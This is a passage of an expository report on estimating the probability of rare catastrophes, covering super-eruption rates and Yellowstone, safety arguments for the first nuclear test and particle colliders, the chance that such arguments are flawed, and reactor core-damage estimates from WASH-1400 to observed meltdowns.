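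Judging from four eruptions of known size, including Pinatubo and Tambora, this threshold corresponds to about magnitude 6.5, and 50 milligrams to about magnitude 7. That conversion gives 3.4 eruptions of at least magnitude 6.5 per thousand years, compared with 2.75 in the estimate from deposits. For magnitude 7, the rates are 0.78 and 0.8. The close agreement is partly luck, because four eruptions are too few to convert sulfate to magnitude reliably. The core may also miss about a fifth of large eruptions, mostly northern ones, and some of its peaks come from smaller volcanoes nearby.

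The table gives the average number of years between eruptions of each size or larger. The Papale figures come from adding the published rates for separate VEI classes, which correspond only roughly to magnitudes.

| Magnitude | Rougier and colleagues (95% interval) | Papale, no correction | Wolff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 110 (80–170) | 70 | – |
| 7 | 1,200 (680–2,100) | 2,700 | 1,300 |
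| 8 | 17,000 (5,200–48,000) | 78,000 | – |

The ice core supports the corrected estimate for magnitude 7 eruptions, which seem to be about twice as common as a plain count of known deposits implies. Wolff and colleagues also found that the running total of eruptions rose almost linearly through two ice ages, which supports the assumption of a constant rate.

The ice core cannot determine the rate of magnitude 8 eruptions, because sulfate does not reliably indicate the size of the very largest eruptions. The amount of sulfate also depends on how much sulfur the magma contained, where the volcano was and how the winds carried the particles. Toba erupted more than 100 times as much material as Samalas in Indonesia did in 1257, but the largest peak that could be Toba's has less than twice as much sulfate as Samalas's and ranks only sixteenth in the core.

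### One law for all sizes, or two?

The estimate of 17,000 years therefore depends on whether smaller eruptions are a reliable guide to super-eruptions. Papale argues that explosive eruptions of all sizes follow a single power law, in which frequency falls by a constant factor each time size increases tenfold. The exponent of 1.95 implies that eruptions become about nine times rarer with each step up the VEI scale. Since each step also releases about ten times as much magma, the rare, very large eruptions contribute at least as much to the total magma released as all the small ones, and the average eruption size does not settle on a stable value as volcanologists measure more eruptions.

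The evidence for this law is weakest at the top of the scale. Papale's rates fall by a factor of between five and eight at each step from VEI 3 to VEI 6, but then by 39 from VEI 6 to VEI 7 and by 28 from VEI 7 to VEI 8. The law passed a statistical test, but VEI 7 and 8 together make up less than one in 10,000 of the eruptions it covers, so the test could hardly have detected a break there. If the law held above VEI 6, there would be a super-eruption about every 5,700 years. That rate fits poorly with the 27,000 years since Taupo, which would have had about a 1% chance of passing without a super-eruption, compared with 20% if the return period is 17,000 years.

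Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010), in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, concluded, contrary to Papale, that different mechanisms operate above magnitude 7. When they extended a model of eruptions up to magnitude 7 to larger ones, it predicted a maximum size far smaller than some known eruptions. Rougier and colleagues, who included Sparks, accept that their use of smaller eruptions would be inappropriate if super-eruptions worked in a fundamentally different way. Their 95% interval does not cover this possibility because it assumes that the curve is smooth.

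If Papale is right, the size of a coming eruption may be impossible to predict. Papale compares volcanoes to a pile of sand on which one more grain can set off a small slide or a huge one. The same processes drive both, and most slides happen to stop early. The USGS expects larger eruptions to follow more intense earthquakes and ground movement, and reports that most scientists think they could detect the build-up to a catastrophic eruption for weeks and perhaps years. But according to Papale, volcanologists have found no robust relationship between these signals and the size of the eruption that follows. A power law in past sizes doesn't prove that such a relationship can't exist, since many different volcanoes together could produce the same pattern.

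### What physics adds at Yellowstone

Papale allows for an exception when there is strong evidence that a volcano has little magma available. Physics can help provide that evidence because magma cannot erupt unless enough of it is liquid. Otherwise it is a stiff mush of crystals with melt between them. The magazine Eos gives the threshold as more than 40% melt. *Is Yellowstone overdue for an eruption?*, which USGS updated in January 2026, puts the melt in Yellowstone's upper magma chamber at only 5–15%.

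Liquid magma conducts electricity well, so geophysicists can locate it by measuring how the ground responds to natural electromagnetic signals from lightning and solar storms. Bennington, Schultz and colleagues (2025), in *The progression of basaltic–rhyolitic melt storage at Yellowstone Caldera*, used this method and found separate reservoirs of rhyolite, the sticky magma that feeds Yellowstone's explosive eruptions. They concluded that none can erupt at present. In a column for USGS, Bennington (2025) describes four of these reservoirs, 4 to 11 km down. Three are about the size of past small eruptions, and the fourth is comparable to the smallest of Yellowstone's three giant ones. Hotter magma from below is heating the fourth reservoir and could enlarge it over hundreds of thousands of years.

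A seismic study from the same year found a sharp, gas-rich cap on the reservoir 3.8 km below the surface. *Inside Yellowstone's Fiery Heart* (2025), an article from TACC, a computing centre at the University of Texas, reports that the reservoir is releasing gas, which may help to prevent an eruption. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have since modelled how movements in the mantle generate the magma under Yellowstone (*Science*, April 2026), but they cannot work out from the magma's origin how often it will erupt.

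USGS puts the annual probability of another giant eruption at Yellowstone at 1 in 730,000. This figure is based only on the average of the two intervals between the three past eruptions, which happened about 2.08 million, 1.3 million and 631,000 years ago. USGS calls an average of two intervals "meaningless". Even if the eruptions came at random at a constant rate, two intervals of this length would be compatible with a return period anywhere from about 260,000 to 6 million years. The rate also may not be constant. Most volcanic systems that have had one super-eruption never have another, and USGS scientists are not convinced that Yellowstone will.

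The average also gives every year the same probability, whether the chamber is full of melt or mostly solid. The imaging suggests that the chance of a giant eruption in the next few years is well below 1 in 730,000, but nobody has a tested way to calculate how far below. Images average over large volumes of rock, so they might miss small pockets that are rich in melt. USGS notes that such pockets can merge within decades to centuries, so a low melt reading today does not guarantee a low probability over the next thousand years.

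*Submillennial timescales of eruptible rhyolite magma*, an August 2026 study of the Aira caldera in Japan, used the count of past super-eruptions to test how long magma stays ready to erupt. No survey has found a melt-rich body larger than 100 cubic kilometres. If magma stayed ready for a million years before each super-eruption, at least one such body should exist now, even at a rate of only 1.4 to 2 super-eruptions per million years. At the rate that Rougier and colleagues found, there should be about 60. If magma stays ready for only 1,000 years, the expected number at that rate falls to 0.06, so finding none is unsurprising.

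Imaging a volcano therefore provides less assurance than tracking an asteroid. Astronomers can usually rule out an impact by a known asteroid for a century, but the melt under a volcano could in principle become eruptible sooner. Yellowstone also contributes little to the global risk. If both published rates are right, it produces only about one in 43 of the world's super-eruptions, so even if we knew it would not have one this century, the chance of one somewhere on Earth would still be about 0.6%.

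## The first nuclear test and particle colliders

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Half a century later, others considered whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Physicists could not estimate a rate for either disaster because they had no physical record of past events, such as craters or ash, and no smaller versions to count. They instead used theory to set an upper limit on the risk. This method requires well-tested laws, which nobody has for AI systems.

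### Could a bomb ignite the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough, fusion might heat the surrounding air and spread. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Hans Bethe, the head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. But the first nuclear test went ahead before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

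Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument a year after the test in a classified report, LA-602 (1946). They compared two rates. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass some of their energy to electrons. The hot electrons emit X-rays, and these escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away, so the three physicists defined a safety factor:

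safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain.

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. Because they lacked data, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they supposed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch, and that each fusion releases as much energy as the most favourable reaction.

Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to split around a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium with perfect efficiency. In a fireball that large, X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off more energy, a loss the factor of 1.6 leaves out.

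A factor of 1.6 is a small margin, since a fusion rate 60% higher than the physicists assumed would have eliminated it. It was reassuring only because they had good reason to think the true rate was lower than they assumed. They conceded that their argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations", and they could not rule out the air burning in some more complicated way.

In the early 1950s, Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds measured the fusion rate with a cyclotron at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Y-12, the nuclear plant that housed the machine, they found the rate too low for ignition to be a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke add that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees.

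### The cosmic-ray argument

In 2000, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State began smashing gold nuclei together. Some people feared it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary matter. A dangerous strangelet would absorb nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

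In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues identified four conditions for a collider to cause a catastrophe by producing strange matter. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would have to be negatively charged, because a positively charged one would repel nuclei. They considered each condition unlikely.

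They also had evidence that did not depend on theories of strange matter. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. About 10²⁸ of these collisions were between iron nuclei at energies like those of earlier colliders, and none destroyed the Moon.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) applied the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Its two main detectors were each expected to record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have hit it with at least as much collision energy as the LHC's protons. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth alone, and some 10³¹ times across the visible universe.

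Cosmic-ray collisions and collider collisions differ in how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so whatever it creates flies on at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and may leave a new particle moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A strangelet that a cosmic ray made on the Moon might break up before it slowed down, whereas one made at RHIC might survive.

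Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) tried to avoid this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space and leave slow-moving products. Stars would collect any strangelets and explode, so the observed number of stellar explosions limits how often strangelets form. Dar and colleagues put the risk from RHIC below 2 in a billion per year. Jaffe and colleagues noted that this limit fails if a strangelet decays before it reaches a star but lasts long enough to do damage on Earth. They thought this possibility far-fetched and relied mainly on the theoretical arguments.

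When RHIC later ran, its collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making a strangelet in these collisions to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace.

### Black holes, white dwarfs and neutron stars

The main fear about the LHC was that it would make microscopic black holes. Ordinary gravity is far too weak for this, but some theories propose extra dimensions of space that would make gravity much stronger at very short distances. Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, which quantum theory predicts but nobody had observed directly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if this expectation were wrong.

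Most of these black holes would start with an electric charge, which would slow them in matter. The Earth would stop the lighter ones made by cosmic rays and the Sun would stop the heavier ones, so the survival of both is evidence that charged black holes are harmless. A neutral black hole made by cosmic rays would pass through either body, but one made at the LHC might stay inside the Earth and grow. The survival of the Earth and the Sun could not rule out that possibility.

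Giddings and Mangano closed this gap with denser stars. A white dwarf packs about the mass of the Sun into a volume like the Earth's, and can stop even a fast, neutral black hole. They then made opposite worst-case assumptions, with black holes growing as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. How fast they grow depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop strengthening gravity:

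- If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to consume the Earth.
- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

Together, the two results cover every possible distance. The white dwarfs had to be heavy enough to stop the black holes, and their magnetic fields had to be weak enough for cosmic rays to reach the surface at full energy. Giddings and Mangano listed eight such stars, between about 100 million and 2.5 billion years old.

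Neutron stars are denser still, but their magnetic fields keep out most of the relevant cosmic rays. But some have a companion star, where cosmic rays could create neutral black holes that would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field. The survival of these pairs is further evidence if cosmic rays include enough light nuclei or if energetic neutrinos from space can also make black holes.

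The paper concludes that there is no significant risk but gives no probability. Its limits apply to the LHC's energies, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, had to repeat the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy.

### Survival as biased evidence

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies this reasoning to the whole record of past catastrophes. Suppose a type of disaster had a 50% chance of happening in some period, and observers would still emerge after only 10% of such disasters. Then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, of worlds with observers would have the disaster in their past. Observers who estimated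 the risk from their own world's history would usually set it far too low. If observers emerged after 90% of the disasters, the share would be 47% and the bias would hardly matter. The bias is therefore small for most eruptions and impacts but severe for anything that destroys a planet.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence without this bias. One source is the survival of objects whose destruction would not have harmed us, such as other planets and old stars. The white dwarfs are also such objects, so their survival is better evidence than the Earth's.

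This approach fails for vacuum decay, another feared result of collisions. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough disturbance might start a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Light from a destroyed region could not reach astronomers before the change did, so they would never observe such a region.

For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's date of formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such events sterilise a given region once every *τ* years on average, the share of regions still untouched at time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*). If *τ* were one billion years, a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang would be about 60 times as likely to have observers as one that formed when the Earth did, so nearly all observers would live on planets older than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom compared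 the Earth's date with a model of when habitable planets formed and concluded with 99.9% confidence that *τ* is more than 1.1 billion years. Using Jaffe and colleagues' estimate that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely to cause a disaster as a collider is, they put the collider risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objected that most catastrophes can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If the danger is constant from then on, early and late planets are equally likely to survive to any given age, so the risk cannot be inferred from the Earth's formation date. This objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would have destroyed the region before the planet could form. But Kent also challenged the factor of 1,000. Under cautious assumptions it falls to 10, which raises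 the limit to 1 in 10 billion, and nobody had shown that those assumptions had a probability much smaller than 1 in a trillion of being right.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Kent's last point applies to every extremely low limit. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far higher than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

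P(event) = P(event given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(event given a flawed argument) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report's argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, and one in 1,000 such arguments is flawed. The overall risk then depends almost entirely on how likely the disaster would be if the argument were flawed.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
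|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The report's figure is therefore credible only if there is a separate reason to think that a disaster would be very unlikely even if the argument failed. Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong matters only for very low probabilities, such as some implausibly small estimates for reactor accidents, and would barely change an estimate of 10%.

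A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but the 1999 strangelet calculation had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Experts can also be badly wrong when the stakes are high. In 1954, Los Alamos designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

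The chance of disaster given a flawed argument is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculated an upper limit on it for the LHC, assuming society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure and called for more work.

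Physicists reply, with good reason, that a mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger. Jaffe and colleagues stressed that the assumptions needed to invalidate the cosmic-ray limits would not make dangerous strangelets more likely, and that several independent theoretical arguments would also have to be wrong for a disaster to occur. If three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept this reasoning and praise the black hole analysis for using it.

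The extra arguments help less if they could share a mistake, like the two generators that shared a fuel tank. If a flaw in one argument raised the chance of a flaw in each of the others to 1 in 10, all three would fail with probability 1 in 100,000. For black holes, one such link makes a disaster less likely. The process that would neutralise a charged black hole relies on principles much like those behind evaporation by Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about neutralisation too. In that case, the black holes would keep their charge and stop inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived.

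The people who check an argument can also share its authors' mistakes. Mangano co-wrote both the black hole analysis and the CERN safety review that relied on it. To reduce this risk, Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the danger, another try to prove it is real, and each criticise the other's work.

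## Reactor core damage

Physicists could not rule out a meltdown as they had ruled out a burning atmosphere, because no law of nature prevents one. An unlucky combination of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes can cause it. American officials wanted to know how probable this was long before any commercial power reactor had melted down. Attempts to estimate the probability failed for two decades before a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, arrived at about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have since melted down three to five times as often, depending on how one counts.

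The core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that melt or badly damage the fuel.

### Early estimates

Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that in 1950 a committee of experts was worried about the reactors that made plutonium for American weapons. The committee told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that proof of a one-in-a-million probability of disaster would settle its concerns. Nobody could supply the proof, though General Electric, which ran the reactors, tried in 1953. Its director of statistics proposed to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimate the chance of each link and combine the results. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, the company realised within eight months that it could not get realistic numbers. Its staff struggled to imagine all the paths to failure, its failure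 records did not suit the calculation, and its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's subjects.

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory's report WASH-740 estimated that an accident at a civilian reactor could kill 3,400 people if the reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The AEC polled experts on the probability, and they put it at around one in a million per reactor-year. Seven years earlier, the committee had said that the same figure would reassure it. Neither the experts nor the committee had calculated the figure. The AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

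The AEC tried again in 1965, when it updated the report. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, used the limited operating data available and concluded that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. This limit was probably correct, but it was too weak to be useful, since it allowed two major accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, based on judgement, failure data and diagrams of reactor systems, gave a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000. The AEC's staff considered them useless, and the commission did not publish the update.

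A narrower dispute, over reactor shutdown systems, showed how extremely low estimates could be wrong. In most years, a nuclear plant has an event that requires the reactor to shut down quickly, such as a loss of the water supply to its steam system. In 1969, E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. General Electric's estimate was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC adviser, called this "nonsense". Epler had allowed for a single cause that could disable all the backups together, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, and a defect of this kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. If a calculation leaves out such causes, five safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts appear to fail together only once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

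### Breaking a meltdown into parts

In 1962, engineers at Bell Labs devised the fault tree for the American ballistic missile programme. Ten years later, the AEC hired Rasmussen to apply fault trees to whole nuclear plants. The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The AEC was abolished before they finished, so its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

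A reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, and the fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the cooling removes. Even after the chain reaction stops, the fuel needs cooling, because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying and produce heat at a few per cent of the reactor's full power. Rasmussen's team therefore narrowed its task to finding every way a reactor could lose its cooling.

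The team sorted the triggering events into two types. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe, pump or valve breaks and the cooling water escapes. In a transient, something else, such as a power cut, forces the reactor to shut down, and then either the shutdown or the cooling fails. For each trigger, the team drew an event tree that showed which safety systems had to work and what would happen if they did not. These trees produced thousands of possible accident paths.

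The team then needed a failure probability for each safety system. There had been too few failures of whole emergency cooling systems to calculate a rate, but pumps, pipes and valves had failed many times. The team used fault trees to combine the failure rates of these parts with the error rates of operators and maintenance crews. Reactors had little operating history, so the team took much of the data from other industries. Where there were no data, experts estimated the probability of a single step, but never of the meltdown itself. For one reactor of each of the two main American types, the team added up the probabilities of all the paths that ended in melted fuel. It then applied the results to the 100 plants it expected to be running by 1980.

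Common-cause failure was the hardest part of the estimate. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a flooded room or a mechanic making the same mistake on each pump. The shared cause disables both pumps with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Both can also fail independently, with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly 11 times the first answer.

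| Pumps installed | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A third pump would make the system 100 times safer if pumps failed independently, but it makes hardly any difference when a single cause can disable all of them. The estimated probability of system failure then depends almost entirely on the share of pump failures that have a common cause. Engineers know less about this share than about any other number in the estimate, because they see far fewer common-cause failures than single ones.

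### One in 20,000

In May 1973, before the team had done much work on fault trees, Rasmussen gave the AEC a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. The August 1974 draft report put the probability of any core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, and the final report put it at about one in 20,000. Wellock writes that the results were a revelation even to Rasmussen and ended the regulators' faith in the one-in-a-million estimate.

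The team also found that most of the calculated risk came from small leaks, human error and several components failing from a common cause. Regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures, such as a break in the largest pipe. A poll of experts could not have revealed how the risk was divided among accidents, because it gives only a total.

According to the study, most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity. The team calculated the harm for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population, and estimated that an accident that quickly killed 1,000 people or more had a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, this is 1 in a million per year, which the summary compared with the chance of a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American town.

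The study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, so the rate of core melts could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. The study conceded that it could not prove it had found every accident path, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the result much.

### The Lewis review

The study drew such strong criticism that in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed seven outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. The study gave operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the estimate, but dealt poorly with failures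 that share a common cause, which lowered it. The reviewers were certain, however, that the stated uncertainty of a factor of five was too small.

Their clearest example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the reactor. A single rod failed once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods were independent, all three would fail with probability 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 disabled all three, the probability would be 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team did not know which assumption was closer to the truth, so they multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. The ordinary average would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher. The evidence did not favour either kind of average, and the reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

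They preferred a calculation based on an actual failure of the shutdown system, which operators had found during a test at a German reactor. One such failure in 659 reactor-years, with the fault lasting about two weeks before a monthly test revealed it, implied that the system would fail about 6 times in 100,000 attempts. This was four or five times the study's estimate, about 17 times lower than Epler's 1969 figure, and some 25 billion times higher than General Electric's.

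The reviewers disagreed about how complete the analysis was. Some were reassured that no accident path discovered since 1975 had even doubled the estimated risk. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that any analysis of such a complex machine could justify high confidence in a rate far below what experience alone supported. The largest American reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The case for a rate as low as 1 in 20,000 therefore depended on the trees.

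In January 1979, the NRC accepted the criticism. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the study's summary and saying that it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. But the commission told its staff to keep using the method to compare accident paths and reactor designs where the data were good enough. An error that affects every path equally makes the total wrong without changing the ranking. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with the interviewer that the study's findings might be right without anyone being able to measure whether they were.

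### Three Mile Island and the second study

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained away, the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The accident combined a small leak with human error, a combination Rasmussen's team had warned about. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC, credits the accident with saving the method, because the official inquiries that followed called for more risk assessment.

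The Three Mile Island accident came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States, according to *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown by then was 2%, and at the top of WASH-1400's range it was about 10%. The evaluation nevertheless found the accident consistent with WASH-1400's probability for a release of that size. A single early accident is weak evidence that the true rate was higher than the estimate.

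Researchers in the nuclear industry thought that Lewis and colleagues had been too harsh. A paper titled *WASH-1400* (1981) compared the study with the records of American, foreign and naval reactors, and concluded that its central estimate could be too low by a factor of four at most. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed on this limit but argued that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. If so, the true rate was below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a meltdown within 400 reactor-years was less than 0.4%.

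The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) repeated the exercise with better methods in NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that it completed in 1990. The NRC had a draft peer reviewed because it planned to rely on the study in carrying out its policy on severe accidents. The five plants included Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed. *Perspectives and Uses*, a part of the new study, shows that the central estimates for both plants had fallen, although the old and new ranges overlapped.

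The estimates fell partly because the plants had changed. At Surry, engineers had discovered that the seals of the main coolant pumps could leak if they lost cooling, which raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. But the owners had also connected the emergency water systems of the site's two reactors so that each could back up the other. The overall estimate went down, and the main danger at both plants was now a station blackout, in which a plant loses both the outside grid and its backup generators. A core damage frequency therefore describes a plant at one moment, and it goes out of date when the owners act on the analysis.

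For each of the five plants, the top of the estimated range was between 10 and 100 times the bottom. These ranges did not account for accidents that the analysts had left out, so the NRC advised caution with any value below 1 in 100,000. Grand Gulf in Mississippi, for example, had a central estimate of around 1 in 1,000,000, but the analysts gave at least a 5% chance that the true value exceeded 1 in 100,000.

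### Meltdowns predicted and observed

The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, about a quarter of them in the United States. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) lists five commercial reactors with serious core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. It classes two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France as minor because less than 1% of the core melted each time.

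| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at American commercial plants | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Accidents at commercial plants worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors damaged in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Damaged reactors, including Saint-Laurent | 7 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,900 |

At the rate Rasmussen's team calculated, there should have been about one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. The chance of three or more would be 8%, so the estimate was probably too low, but bad luck could also explain the difference. Three accidents are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 reactor-years.

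The experts polled in 1957 did much worse. They were asked about accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity. There have been two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At a rate of one per million reactor-years, the chance of two or more by now would be about 1 in 5,000. The observed rate is about 100 times the experts' estimate.

The two estimates are not fully comparable. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, whereas Chernobyl had a Soviet design that used graphite and lacked a full containment building. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in the 5,000 reactor-years of American operation would be 22%, so the one that occurred is unsurprising. Designs and procedures have also improved since 1975, partly because of the study, so the total combines reactors with very different risks.

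People also disagree about whether to count early reactors. Wheatley and colleagues list accidents at seven experimental and demonstration reactors between 1952 and 1969, but consider it misleading to count them because these reactors were small. They also exclude reactors at weapons facilities, such as the one that burned at Windscale in England in 1957, because these had a different purpose and ran under very different conditions and oversight. Both exclusions make sense for estimating the risk from a modern power station, but an estimate of how often the first machines of a new kind go wrong would need to include the experimental reactors.

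The count of meltdowns is three or five depending on whether the three at Fukushima, which had a common cause, are counted as one. An earthquake cut the site off from the grid, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. The chance of losing all three reactors was therefore close to the chance of a wave high enough to flood the site. Fukushima counts as one event when estimating how often something triggers a meltdown, though an estimate of the damage has to include all three reactors.

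Analysts already knew about both the trigger and the sequence. Lewis and colleagues had included floods and tsunamis in a list of eight kinds of common cause in 1978, and NUREG-1150 had identified station blackout as a leading danger. The plant's owner had prepared for a much lower wave. If an event tree uses the wrong frequency for the trigger, it can give the wrong probability even when it includes the accident that occurs.

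### Near misses

Analysts can use close calls, which they call precursors, to test an estimate without waiting for a meltdown. For each precursor, they mark the parts that broke as failed in the plant's event tree and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

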